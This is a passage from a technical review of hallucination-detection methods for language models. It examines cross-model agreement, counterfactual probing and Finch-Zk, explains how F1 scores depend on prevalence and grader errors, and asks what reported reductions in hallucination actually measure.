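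If five models all answer "Gillette", comparing their answers won't reveal the error. A program that alters the statement would probably replace Gillette with other brands, and a model that has learned the slogan will reject them. The correct answer doesn't name a brand, so swapping brand names would never produce it.

Gorbett and colleagues measured how often models share such errors. With the same correction for saying yes, the average pair accepted 21 percent of TruthfulQA's false claims together, compared with 13.3 percent across all five datasets. Confidence was also a poor guide to truth. Models were wrong on 39 percent of the half of TruthfulQA claims they were most confident about, and on 12 to 26 percent of the equivalent half in the other datasets.

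Measures of how well two texts fit together can even score a myth above the truth. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports that a classifier trained to recognise entailment had an AUROC of 0.311 on TruthfulQA, so it usually ranked false answers above true ones. The false answers tend to be short and definite, while the true ones are longer and more hedged. These results illustrate how the tests fail, but they are weak evidence about current frontier models, which may have learned the answers to a benchmark that has been public for years. TruthfulQA's creators have also had to remove questions whose answers were out of date.

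Outdated knowledge creates a similar problem, because a model may have learned from text that was correct when it was written but no longer is. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, wrote 3,511 questions about who held a position or owned a company in a given year. They put these questions to six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, whose training data ended between September 2022 and June 2024. Llama 2, one of the six, named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, although the coach was Luis Enrique.

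The researchers tested whether measures of uncertainty could separate facts that had changed after training from facts that hadn't. Token probabilities, semantic entropy and classifiers trained to detect errors or uncertainty had average AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.56, so they indicated hardly any more uncertainty about facts that had changed. When a model named someone who had left the position before the model's training ended, an alarm based on high entropy missed 55 percent of the errors. In 31 percent of these cases, entropy was lower than for the median correct answer.

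When a fact changes, such as who coaches a team, a model with more recent training data may give the new answer, so comparing it with an older model can reveal the change. The comparison can't reveal a change that happened after all the models were trained. Altering the statement doesn't help either, because a model with no training data about the new coach has no information that would favor his name over the old coach's.

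Elbadry and colleagues got a better signal from a small classifier trained on the models' activations, using facts known to have changed or stayed the same. It reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93 on new facts. A simple estimate based on how often a position had changed holders in the past scored 0.71 on the questions where it could be used, which was also better than every measure of doubt. That estimate requires a historical record, so it isn't a zero-resource check.

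### Lone experts and questions with several answers

Comparing models can also count against the only model that has learned the answer. In the Colombian law test, the majority vote overruled at least one correct model on about 43 multiple-choice questions, although some of those models may have been right by chance.

The problem could be greater when models write their own answers. Manrique and colleagues also asked 737 questions without options, and no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. Only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct, and the rest were either the wrong provision or didn't exist. Invented provisions will often differ between models, so comparing answers should reveal many of them. But if only the target model cites the right provision, its citation will also differ from the others.

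Suppose this model cites the correct article and all ten of Finch-Zk's samples cite other articles. The sentence gets a hallucination score of 1, and the method flags the only correct answer. If instead one sample is correct and the other nine repeat the target's error, the score is 0.18 and the method misses the error. Altering the statement could help in the first case, because a model that has learned the correct article number should firmly reject other numbers. However, a model that has firmly learned a wrong number would do the same. When other models contradict a statement and the target rejects every alternative to it, the two tests together can't show whether the statement is correct.

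Some questions have several correct answers, so two different answers may not contradict each other. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared 16 measures of uncertainty on three versions of 539 questions. One version had a single right answer, one had several, and one left out information needed to answer. For example, "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" has two right answers, "Royalists" and "Parliamentarians". A model that has learned both may give each one half the time. Its semantic entropy is then 0.69, the same as for a model that splits evenly between a right answer and a wrong one.

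Counterfactual probing can fail in the same way. If a program replaces "Royalists" with "Parliamentarians" and the model gives both statements a confidence of 0.95, the sensitivity is 0 and the detector flags a correct answer. Checking that the two statements are incompatible would prevent this.

The next table shows how well four of the measures ranked answers by correctness, averaged over five models. A score of 0 means the ranking was no better than random, and 1 means it was perfect. The last column covers both the questions that had one right answer and the unclear questions, for which the correct response was to ask for clarification.

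| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | Clear and unclear questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Consistency of repeated answers | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

On average, all 16 measures did worse outside the simplest case, although a few improved slightly for two of the models. Questions with several right answers made models look uncertain even when they were correct. When a question was unclear, models almost never asked for clarification. They usually chose one interpretation and answered it consistently, so they looked more certain than when they answered clear questions wrongly.

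### Wrong despite knowing the answer

Simhi and colleagues found that confidence sometimes fails to show what a model has learned. They asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each question six times and counted the answer as known if all six replies were correct. Then they asked again with a different introduction and a different worked example. Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal all six times, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

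Between 4 and 14 percent of the known answers became wrong, depending on the model, questions and prompt. To check that the models really had the knowledge, the researchers adjusted their activations in a direction associated with correct answers. This corrected 13 to 21 percent of the errors on known questions, but only 5 to 7 percent of those on questions the model had never answered correctly.

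The researchers next counted how many errors on known questions came with high certainty, using three measures of certainty, including semantic entropy. They set the threshold where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9 and 43 percent of the errors were above it. With ordinary prompts, these errors occurred on less than about 5 percent of the questions a model knew, but a confidence check would accept them. Methods that made a model abstain when it was uncertain handled most hallucinations well but did much worse on these high-certainty errors.

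A second model is more useful for catching errors on questions a model knows than for catching popular myths. Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of models on questions that both knew. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong after the prompt changed, both got only 9 to 16 percent wrong. Rewording the question should also help, since different prompts caused different errors. However, high-certainty errors recurred across prompts more often than randomly chosen errors did, so a single rewording may not catch them. All of these models are small and date from 2024, so the rates may differ for current ones.

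### Is correlation with truth enough?

Agreement between models doesn't prove that a claim is true, but if agreement is correlated with truth, it can save work by showing which claims to check first. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 claims are false, and two models with an error correlation of 0.3 jointly accept 480 true claims and about 31 false ones. The other 489 claims contain about 169 of the 200 errors. Checking only those would find about 85 percent of the errors, whereas checking the same number of claims at random would find about 49 percent.

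Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Consensus is Not Verification* that polling models gave no consistent gain in accuracy over a single answer on five benchmarks, even at 25 times the cost. Polling could still help identify the answers most in need of checking.

Triage works best on clear questions with one right answer, particularly when the model can judge what it knows. On such questions in *Why Don't You Know?*, stated confidence scored 0.855 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.427 for Llama 3.1 8B. Triage can also help a little among claims that two models have already accepted. Gorbett and colleagues ranked these claims by how close the less certain of two probes came to rejecting them. Among the most doubtful 10 percent, 23 percent were false, compared with 10 percent of all the accepted claims. The ranking needed no labels, but the probes had to be trained on labeled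 data.

Ordinary confidence measures save less work when checking for outdated facts. Elbadry and colleagues simulated a user who could look up only 20 percent of the answers. Checking the answers with the highest entropy at the first token found 45 percent of the outdated ones, compared with the 20 percent expected from random choice. Their trained classifier found 63 percent. In a second simulation, which counted differently, the best confidence-based method found 34 percent and the classifier found 66 percent.

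When a consensus is challenged, a changed answer is more informative than an unchanged one. In *Unanimously Wrong*, telling a model to argue against its unanimous answer changed none of 746 answers. Showing it retrieved documents with evidence for another answer had more effect, though this is no longer a zero-resource test. With the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, 15.4 percent of wrong unanimous answers changed, compared with 3.7 percent of correct ones. Before the challenge, 6.2 percent of the unanimous answers were wrong. These figures imply that about 22 percent of the changed answers had been wrong, which makes changed answers worth checking. They also imply that 5.5 percent of the unchanged answers were wrong, only slightly less than the rate before the challenge.

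The larger difficulty is that users may not know which kind of question they are asking. They also can't assume that a ratio measured on trivia holds for medicine or recent events. Gorbett and colleagues trained classifiers to find false claims that two models had both accepted. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.82 on the datasets used for training but about 0.65 on others, and some did worse than guessing. Agreement is therefore a reasonable basis for triage if someone has tested it on similar questions and a few missed errors would do little harm.

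The claims that pass need checking too, because a user who checks only the flagged ones can't tell how many errors the others contain. Checking a random sample of accepted claims against a reliable source gives an estimate of their error rate. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the error rate among accepted claims of that kind is probably below 1 percent.

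## How should a reported F1 score be read?

Goel and colleagues report an F1 of 0.65 for Finch-Zk's classification of whole answers, and Feng reports 0.816 for counterfactual probing. These scores aren't directly comparable, because F1 depends on the share of false statements in the test, and that share differed between the two.

### The score for flagging everything

A program that flags every statement has perfect recall, and its precision equals the prevalence p, the share of statements that are false. Its F1 is therefore:

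F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

A program that flags every statement as false gets an F1 of 0.67 on balanced data, where half the statements are false. Flagging statements at random gives the same precision but lower recall, so 0.67 is the highest expected F1 on such data without any information about the statements.

The table compares this score with that of the hypothetical detector used earlier to explain F1. That detector flagged 75 percent of false statements and 12.5 percent of true ones.

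| Share of statements that are false | F1 for flagging everything | F1 of the detector | Precision of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

How the detector treats true and false statements does not change from row to row, but its F1 is more than twice as high in the first row as in the last.

The share of answers that contain errors can vary widely between datasets. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, labelled 900 answers that three small open models gave to questions from common datasets. They found errors in 72 percent of the answers on HotpotQA and 30 percent on TriviaQA. A detector that flagged every answer would have an F1 score of 0.84 on HotpotQA and 0.47 on TriviaQA.

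F1 also depends on what the detector is looking for. Gupta and Buscaldi trained classifiers to find both where a false passage begins and the tokens that continue it. The continuing tokens are much more common, and the researchers point out that this inflates the F1 for finding them, which reached 0.80 for one model.

### How many of FELM's answers are wrong?

Finch-Zk's detection scores come from FELM, a set of 847 ChatGPT answers with marked errors. *FELM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) divides these answers into segments, mostly single sentences. Two experts checked every segment, often by searching the web. They agreed on 91 percent of all segments, but on only 82 percent of those about world knowledge. Nearly half of the answers concern mathematics or reasoning, so a FELM score measures how well a method detects errors in those areas as well as false facts.

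The share of false items follows from Finch-Zk's published results. Recall and balanced accuracy give the false alarm rate, which is the share of true items that the detector flags. Adding precision gives the ratio of false to true items:

false alarm rate = 1 + recall − 2 × balanced accuracy

false items / true items = precision / (1 − precision) × false alarm rate / recall

For whole answers, Finch-Zk has a precision of 0.838, a recall of 0.532 and a balanced accuracy of 0.740. These values imply a false alarm rate of 0.052 and a ratio of 0.51 between answers with an error and answers without one, so about 34 percent of the answers contain an error. For sentences, the published precision of 0.458, recall of 0.531 and balanced accuracy of 0.698 imply that about 18 percent contain an error. Both estimates closely match Chen and colleagues' own counts of 33.3 percent of answers and 785 of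 4,425 segments (17.7 percent). Flagging everything would therefore give an F1 score of about 0.50 on answers and 0.30 on sentences.

These averages cover subjects with very different error rates. ChatGPT made errors in 46 percent of its answers about world knowledge and 23 percent of its answers to reasoning problems. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to find the errors, its F1 score on world knowledge was 0.50, below the 0.63 it would have got by flagging every answer as wrong. On reasoning, it scored 0.66, above the 0.37 for flagging every answer.

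F1 can also rank a nearly useless detector above a better one. In one setup, models checked each claim in an answer separately. On whole answers, the open model Vicuna-33B had an F1 of 0.49 and GPT-4 had 0.46. Vicuna flagged about four fifths of all answers, and its precision was 0.35, barely above the 0.33 prevalence of hallucinated answers. GPT-4's precision was 0.54.

### Where "6–39%" comes from

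Goel and colleagues report that Finch-Zk's F1 is 6–39 percent higher than that of existing approaches. The table shows their results on a scale from 0 to 100, plus a row calculated for a method that flags everything. The gains are relative to the first GPT-4 judge.

| Method | Sentences: F1 | Gain | Answers: F1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 30 | – | 50 | – |
| GPT-4 judge | 35.4 | – | 48.3 | – |
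| GPT-4 judge, step-by-step reasoning | 42.0 | 18.6% | 53.8 | 11.4% |
| GPT-4 judge, with documents | 48.3 | 36.4% | 56.9 | 17.8% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 46.8 | 32.2% | 62.0 | 28.4% |
| Finch-Zk | 49.2 | 39.0% | 65.1 | 34.8% |

The 39 percent is the relative gain from 35.4 to 49.2, a difference of 13.8 points. Goel and colleagues took the GPT-4 results from the FELM paper, which used the March 2023 version, while Finch-Zk's samples came from much newer models. The gain therefore reflects about two years of progress in language models as well as the method.

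On whole answers, the GPT-4 judge got a lower F1 than it would have by flagging every answer. Its flags were still informative, since 62 percent of them were right, nearly twice the prevalence of errors. Its F1 was low because of its low recall, as it flagged only 39 percent of the answers that contained errors.

SelfCheckGPT is a fairer comparison because Goel and colleagues ran it themselves with equivalent settings. Finch-Zk led it by 2.4 points on sentences and 3.1 on answers, a relative gain of about 5 percent on both. The 6 percent figure seems to come from subtracting one percentage from another, since 34.8 − 28.4 = 6.4. Goel and colleagues' figure of around 17 percent for the gain on answers over the judge with documents also fits this explanation, because it matches 34.8 − 17.8, while 65.1 is only 14.4 percent more than 56.9. On sentences, the gain over that judge was 0.9 points,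 or 2 percent, which is below the 6 percent given as the bottom of the range.

Finch-Zk's entire advantage over SelfCheckGPT on whole answers was in raising fewer false alarms. The results imply that Finch-Zk flagged about 29 of the 565 correct answers, and SelfCheckGPT about 54. Of the 282 answers with errors, Finch-Zk flagged about 150 and SelfCheckGPT about 151. The difference of 25 false alarms is unlikely to be chance, but it depends on the settings. With five samples instead of ten, Finch-Zk would have flagged about 44 correct answers and about 163 with errors.

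Finch-Zk's F1 of 0.65 on FELM is well above the 0.50 that flagging everything would score. On balanced data, the same recall and false alarm rate would give an F1 of 0.67, no better than flagging everything. Few of the flags would be wrong, but the threshold would be too strict for a good F1 on balanced data because it would miss nearly half of the errors.

### The judge mattered more than the mix of models

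Goel and colleagues also changed parts of Finch-Zk one at a time. The figures in brackets are changes in points from the default.

| Version | Sentences: F1 | Answers: F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 49.2 | 65.1 |
| One sampler model instead of four | 48.5 (−0.7) | 62.0 (−3.1) |
| Two weaker samplers added | 50.9 (+1.7) | 64.7 (−0.4) |
| One stronger sampler added | 50.7 (+1.5) | 64.0 (−1.1) |
| Judge rates the whole answer at once | – | 46.5 (−18.6) |
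| Same judge, all sentences in one request | 49.1 (−0.1) | 71.7 (+6.6) |
| Llama 4 Scout as judge | 53.3 (+4.1) | 76.3 (+11.2) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet as judge, all sentences in one request | 56.1 (+6.9) | 74.3 (+9.2) |

With a single sampler model, Finch-Zk's F1 on answers was the same as SelfCheckGPT's. This suggests that Finch-Zk's lead on answers came from using several models, although the effect was small. Switching the judge to Llama 4 Scout changed F1 by more than three times as much.

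Part of that gain came from flagging more answers. Llama 4 Scout raised recall from 53 to 81 percent, while precision fell from 84 to 73 percent. But balanced accuracy also rose, from 74 to 83 percent, so the new judge was better at separating good answers from bad ones.

This may be because a stronger judge compares texts more accurately, or because it recognises errors from its own knowledge, regardless of the samples. Asking the same judge about each sentence without samples would help distinguish these explanations. The published comparison includes this test only with the GPT-4 of 2023. Until someone runs it with a current model, the better F1 can't be attributed to cross-model comparison alone.

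### Feng's 0.816

Feng's main test was much smaller. He selected 100 question–answer pairs from TruthfulQA, balanced between truthful and misleading answers, so flagging everything would score 0.67. He reports these results:

| Method | F1 | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual probing | 0.816 | 0.800 | 0.833 | 0.850 |
| Self-consistency | 0.786 | 0.801 | 0.772 | 0.785 |
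| SelfCheckGPT | 0.774 | 0.789 | 0.759 | 0.773 |
| Fact-checking with outside sources | 0.752 | 0.771 | 0.734 | 0.751 |
| Stated confidence | 0.721 | 0.748 | 0.695 | 0.720 |

If 50 of 100 answers are false, a recall of 0.800 means that the detector flagged 40 of them. A precision of 0.833 means that it also flagged 8 of the 50 true answers. These counts match the reported F1, but they give an accuracy of (40 + 42) / 100 = 0.82, not the reported 0.850. No set of 100 answers, balanced or not, can produce all four figures reported for probing.

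The other rows have a similar problem. With 50 false answers, recall can change only in steps of 0.02, so a single run can't produce 0.748 or 0.801, though averaging over runs or datasets could. Feng introduces the table as a summary across datasets but also gives 0.816 as the F1 for TruthfulQA alone, so it is unclear which data the figures describe.

Counterfactual probing's F1 score is 0.03 higher than self-consistency's. Their recall is practically equal, so the difference comes from precision. In a balanced set of 100 answers, counterfactual probing would raise about 8 false alarms and self-consistency about 12. Even if the two methods disagreed on only those four answers, one of them would be right on all four by chance in one test out of eight.

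With these counts, an F1 of 0.816 has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.73 to 0.90. Feng mentions calculating confidence intervals by resampling the data 1,000 times, but the tables contain only single values.

He also adjusted the sensitivity thresholds and the variance weight to maximise F1 on TruthfulQA, and doesn't say whether he excluded the 100 test answers from this tuning. If he included them, the score is probably higher than the method would get on new data. The same concern applies to Finch-Zk's thresholds.

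Feng reports a more encouraging F1 of 0.824 on a second dataset of 200 factual statements, but he doesn't state how many of the statements were false. A third dataset contained 50 known hallucinations from GPT-4. If it contained nothing else, a detector that flagged everything would get an F1 of 1.

### The same detector on ordinary text

Detectors are usually run on text that is mostly true. Suppose Feng's detector flags 80 percent of false statements and 16 percent of true ones, as his precision and recall imply for balanced data. If a user runs it on 1,000 statements, of which 50 are false, it flags 40 of the false statements and 152 of the true ones. About four out of five warnings are then wrong. Precision falls from 0.83 to 0.21 and F1 falls to 0.33, although the detector hasn't changed.

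*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured this effect with one detector on three datasets. On two of them, where 100 and 82 percent of the items were real cases, the detector's precision averaged 0.955. On the third, where only 10.5 percent were, its precision was 0.183, close to the 0.177 predicted from recall, false alarm rate and prevalence.

Low prevalence can also reverse a ranking by F1. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested whether language models can recognise faulty references in scientific papers without looking anything up. About 54 percent of the references in their main test were fabricated or altered, but they consider 2 percent realistic for conference submissions. The last two columns below follow from each model's recall and false alarm rate.

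| Detector | Recall | False alarm rate | F1 in the test | Precision at 2% | F1 at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 10% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 4% | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 3% | 0.05 |
| Flag everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 2% | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 16% | 0.24 |

In the test, Gemini did worse than flagging every reference, yet it would have the best precision and F1 if 2 percent of references were faulty. In 1,000 references at that rate, Gemini would find about 10 of the 20 faulty ones and raise 49 false alarms, while Claude would find about 18 and raise 158. A conference with enough staff to check more warnings might therefore still prefer Claude.

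These calculations assume that recall and the false alarm rate stay the same on new material. Prevalence alone doesn't change them, but a change of subject or prompt can. When Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on papers mostly too recent to be in its training data, its false alarm rate rose from 41 to 76 percent. In a smaller test, rewording the prompt changed models' false alarm rates by 10 to 37 points. Feng's 16 percent may therefore not hold for news articles or medical advice.

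### Shortcuts in the questions and answers

A detector can also score well without using any information about what the target model knows. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used only the question to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer it correctly. They trained a classifier on representations of the questions from a tiny language model with 23 million parameters. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

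A classifier can recognise some of the features that make one question easier than another. If a model is good at science and bad at history, the subject alone predicts many of its errors. The form of the question matters too, because a guess is right half the time on yes-or-no questions and almost never on open ones.

Seo and colleagues then split one dataset, ParaRel, so that the training and test questions covered different subjects.

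| Information used to predict errors | AUROC, same subjects | AUROC, different subjects |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Llama's activations | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Llama's token probabilities for a one-word answer | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The classifier with access to Llama's activations seemed excellent at first, but much of its score came from recognising subjects. Token probabilities seemed the weakest method on familiar subjects but were the best on new ones.

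Finch-Zk and Feng's method don't train a classifier on questions, so they can't learn these shortcuts in the same way. Their scores may still partly reflect how hard a subject is, since models are likely to disagree more on hard subjects. Knowing a subject's difficulty helps a user decide whether it needs checking, but it doesn't help them choose between two answers on that subject. Reporting results for each subject separately would show whether a detector can help with that choice.

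The wording of the answers can also reveal which ones are false, a problem that affects TruthfulQA, the source of Feng's test. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) classified TruthfulQA answers as true or false without the questions, using six surface features such as length, hedging and the number of negations. The classifier was right 69 percent of the time on 790 pairs of true and false answers. Negation was the most useful feature because the correct response to a question about a myth is often a denial.

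In Feng's test, stated confidence was right 72 percent of the time. The two figures come from different selections of answers, but they are close enough that anyone using TruthfulQA should also report a surface-feature baseline. An older multiple-choice version had an even larger flaw, since simple rules could reach 79.6 percent accuracy with the question hidden (TurnTrout, 2025, *Gaming TruthfulQA*).

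Errors that a model was asked to write are especially easy to recognise. In HaluEval, a dataset for which researchers prompted a model to hallucinate, the false answers to one set of questions average 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for the correct ones. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval but only 0.66 to 0.69 on errors that models had made naturally. FELM avoids this problem by using errors ChatGPT made while answering ordinary prompts.

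### When the grader is wrong

People labelled FELM, but many other tests use a program to mark which answers are false. A common choice is ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE and a GPT-4o mini judge with human verdicts on 200 answers, chosen to include many on which the two disagreed. Both found 96 percent of the errors, but only 40 percent of the answers that ROUGE marked as false were false, compared with 74 percent for the judge.

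Such mistakes can make a detector look much better than it is. On one set of questions, a score based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.85 with ROUGE's labels and 0.58 with the judge's. The paper reports this as a drop of 45.9 percent, which is the difference divided by the lower value. The usual calculation divides by the original value and gives a drop of 31 percent.

A language model used as a judge may also apply the wrong definition of an error. For example, the reference answer to a question about a bridge might be "1931", and the answering model might correctly add the name of the river. A judge model prompted to check whether the reference supports the whole answer should mark it as unsupported, even though it is true. Valjakka and colleagues found this kind of false alarm with seven judge models. Prompting the judges to check factual correctness instead of support improved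 agreement with the human labels for most combinations of judge and answering model, but the automated labels still agreed with people much less than two people agreed with each other.

If a grader's mistakes are random, they pull AUROC towards 0.5. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) derives the relationship, where e is the share of wrong labels:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2e) + e

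With 10 percent of the labels wrong, a true AUROC of 0.90 appears as 0.82. Mistakes that the grader shares with the detector raise the measured score instead. If both mark the same myth as true, the test counts the detector's error as a correct answer.

Researchers can correct an overall error rate if they know how often the judge is wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating this from a sample that both people and the judge have labelled. If the judge accepts a share a of correct answers and rejects a share b of false ones, the standard correction is:

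true accuracy = (judged accuracy + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

Suppose the judge accepts 90 percent of correct answers, rejects 95 percent of false ones, and rates 73 percent of all answers as correct. The true accuracy is (0.73 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 80 percent. Without this correction, the prevalence of false answers would appear to be 27 percent instead of 20, and the F1 for flagging everything would be too high. The correction adjusts the total but can't identify which labels are wrong.

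### What a report should state

The most useful addition to a reported F1 is four counts: how many false and true statements the test contained, and how many of each the detector flagged. Readers can calculate precision, recall, balanced accuracy and the score for flagging everything from these, and estimate precision at the prevalence they expect. Each comparison also needs a few details about how the researchers ran it:

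- Which data they used to choose the thresholds, and whether they kept the test data separate.
- The difference from each baseline in points, with a confidence interval that takes into account that both methods judged the same statements.
- The score of the same judge model working alone, so that a newer model doesn't make the method look better.
- The scores of simple baselines that see only the question or only the surface features of the answer.
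- Who or what labelled the statements, and by which definition of an error.

If a language model did the labelling, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting its error rates against human labels, the sample size used to estimate them, and whether the researchers estimated them separately for each model. A judge may be more lenient towards one model than another. When two models are nearly tied, even a small uncorrected bias can put the wrong one ahead.

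## What does a reported reduction in hallucination measure?

Both of the August 2025 methods also rewrite the statements they flag. Feng reports that rewriting lowered hallucination scores by an average of 24.5 percent. Goel and colleagues report up to 9 percentage points more correct answers, and an improvement of 111.8 percent on another measure. Figures like these can refer to four different quantities, and a rewrite can improve one without improving the others.

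| Quantity | Reported change | Does measuring it require known answers? |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's own score | Feng: 0.734 to 0.489 | no |
| A judge model's grade | Goel and colleagues: 42.9% to 90.9% accurate | only if the judge sees a reference |
| Right final answers | Goel and colleagues: 68.2% to 76.8% | yes |
| Number of false statements | neither paper counts them | yes |

### A lower score from the same detector

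The reported 24.5 percent reduction is the difference between two scores on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.734 − 0.489 = 0.245). In relative terms, the score fell by 33 percent. The score is the detector's own estimate of how suspect the statements were, and doesn't show how many were false before or after. Feng also reports successful edits in 78.5 percent of cases, but doesn't define success.

The program chooses an edit according to the type of error it suspects:

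- For names and attributes, it adds a qualifier such as "likely" or "reportedly".
- For dates, it changes "in 1945" to "around 1945".
- For numbers, it changes "exactly four" to "approximately four".
- For causes, it describes a correlation instead.

None of these rules replaces a wrong fact with the right one, so they can't explain corrections such as changing the date of the fall of the Berlin Wall from 1988 to late 1989. The rules can also make a true statement worse, for example by changing "the human heart has four chambers" to "the human heart has approximately four chambers."

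Hedging can lower the score. Suppose a bridge opened in 1931, but a model wrote 1932 and gives that year and each of four neighbouring years a confidence of 0.60. The sensitivity is 0, so the score, 1 − sensitivity, is 1. The program changes the sentence to "The bridge opened around 1932" and writes new probes, such as "around 1950". If the model gives the vaguer sentence 0.90 and the new probes 0.10, the score falls to 0.20. The sentence is now true, but the reader still doesn't know the year. The score could have fallen just as far if the original year had been right.

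Some of the drop may not come from the edits. A statement can exceed the threshold partly because the program happened to write probes that the model rated as plausible. If the program scored the flagged statements again with new probes, their average score would probably fall even with no change to the text. Feng doesn't report a comparison with flagged statements left unedited, which would show how large this effect is.

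### When hedging is an honest improvement

Hedging can still be useful. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, define a hallucination as a confident error, so a wrong answer that the model presents as a guess, for example by adding "probably", doesn't count. If any false statement counts as a hallucination, the wrong guess is still one, but the reader knows it may be wrong.

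They mainly argue that refusing to answer withholds too many right answers. They simulated a model that is wrong 25 percent of the time and whose confidence has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5 percent by abstaining, the model would have to withhold 52 percent of its right answers. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, it would have to withhold about 28 percent. Hedging keeps those answers available, but it only helps if it reflects the model's uncertainty about each answer. If a model adds "probably" to everything, the reader can't tell which answers to doubt.

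Feng's program partly meets this condition because it hedges only the statements it flags. But it would also hedge true statements that it flags by mistake, and it would leave firmly held falsehoods confidently worded.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that misplaced hedges make people less likely to accept correct statements. When the researchers hedged all the false statements and no others, people's acceptance of those statements fell from 59 to 34 percent. When the hedges followed the model's own uncertainty, 69 percent of them were on false statements. Acceptance of the hedged false statements fell from 57 to 41 percent, a difference that could be due to chance, while acceptance of the hedged correct statements fell from 87 to 49 percent. At those rates, 100 hedges would lead people to accept about 11 fewer false statements and roughly as many fewer true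 ones.

Unlike "probably", date ranges and rounded numbers change what a sentence claims. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) made answers less specific until they reached a chosen level of accuracy, using questions with known answers to set the level. On new questions, accuracy rose as the answers became vaguer. At one setting, a model they trained to do this rewriting changed a man's birth date from 8 May 1994 to "the year 1994", which is still useful. At a stricter setting, it wrote that he was born on a day that isn't a common birthdate, which gives almost no information. Checking the rewrites against known answers let Jiang and colleagues show that the vaguer claims were true more often, which they could not have shown from a fall in a detector's score.

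### Finch-Zk's two rounds of correction

Finch-Zk is designed to replace wrong facts instead of softening them. An "improver", by default the model that wrote the answer, does the rewriting in two stages.

The improver first works on single sentences. For each sentence labeled "contradiction" or "neutral", it receives a short summary of the suspected error and the judge's notes on the conflicts with the samples. It looks for recurring conflicts and rewrites the sentence to remove them. The program then puts the new sentences back into the answer and leaves the rest unchanged. In the passage about Leslie Lamport, this stage changed the university that granted his doctorate from Berkeley to Brandeis.

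Next, the improver receives the question, the corrected answer and the samples, with instructions to fix anything inaccurate or incomplete. It rewrites the whole answer, so it can change sentences that had passed the check and add new claims. It added Lamport's full birth date, his work on the typesetting system LaTeX, and three more awards to the passage about him. The summary of changes lists the Byzantine Generals' Problem among the topics missing from the original, but the rewrite doesn't mention it either.

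### More right answers

Goel and colleagues tested the corrections on the 198 multiple-choice questions of GPQA Diamond. The results are their most solid evidence because a program can check each chosen option against the answer key. The table shows the number of right answers.

| Method | Llama 4 Maverick | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 135 (68.2%) | 142 (71.7%) |
| Vote among answers from several models | 146 (73.7%) | 141 (71.2%) |
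| Correction based on SelfCheckGPT | 150 (75.8%) | 141 (71.2%) |
| Finch-Zk | 152 (76.8%) | 150 (75.8%) |

Finch-Zk gave Llama 17 more right answers and Claude 8 more. For Llama, correction based on SelfCheckGPT gave 15 more, and a simple vote, with no correction of sentences, gave 11 more. Goel and colleagues write that they used Claude 4 Sonnet to generate SelfCheckGPT's samples, so in that test too, Llama seems to have had help from a model that did better on these questions.

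How much of this could be luck depends on how many right answers the correction spoiled. If it fixed c answers and spoiled b out of n, the standard error of the gain is:

standard error = √(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n

*Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) uses this formula to compare a model's answers to the same questions before and after training. Goel and colleagues report only the net gains, so the next table gives 95 percent intervals, in percentage points, for three possible values of b.

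| Right answers spoiled | Llama's gain (17 questions) | Claude's gain (8 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 to 12.5 | 1.3 to 6.8 |
| 5 | 3.6 to 13.6 | −0.1 to 8.2 |
| 10 | 2.7 to 14.5 | −1.2 to 9.2 |

Llama's gain is probably real, but Claude's could be due to chance if the correction made five or more right answers wrong. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard intervals like these tend to be too narrow on small tests, so the true uncertainty may be somewhat larger.

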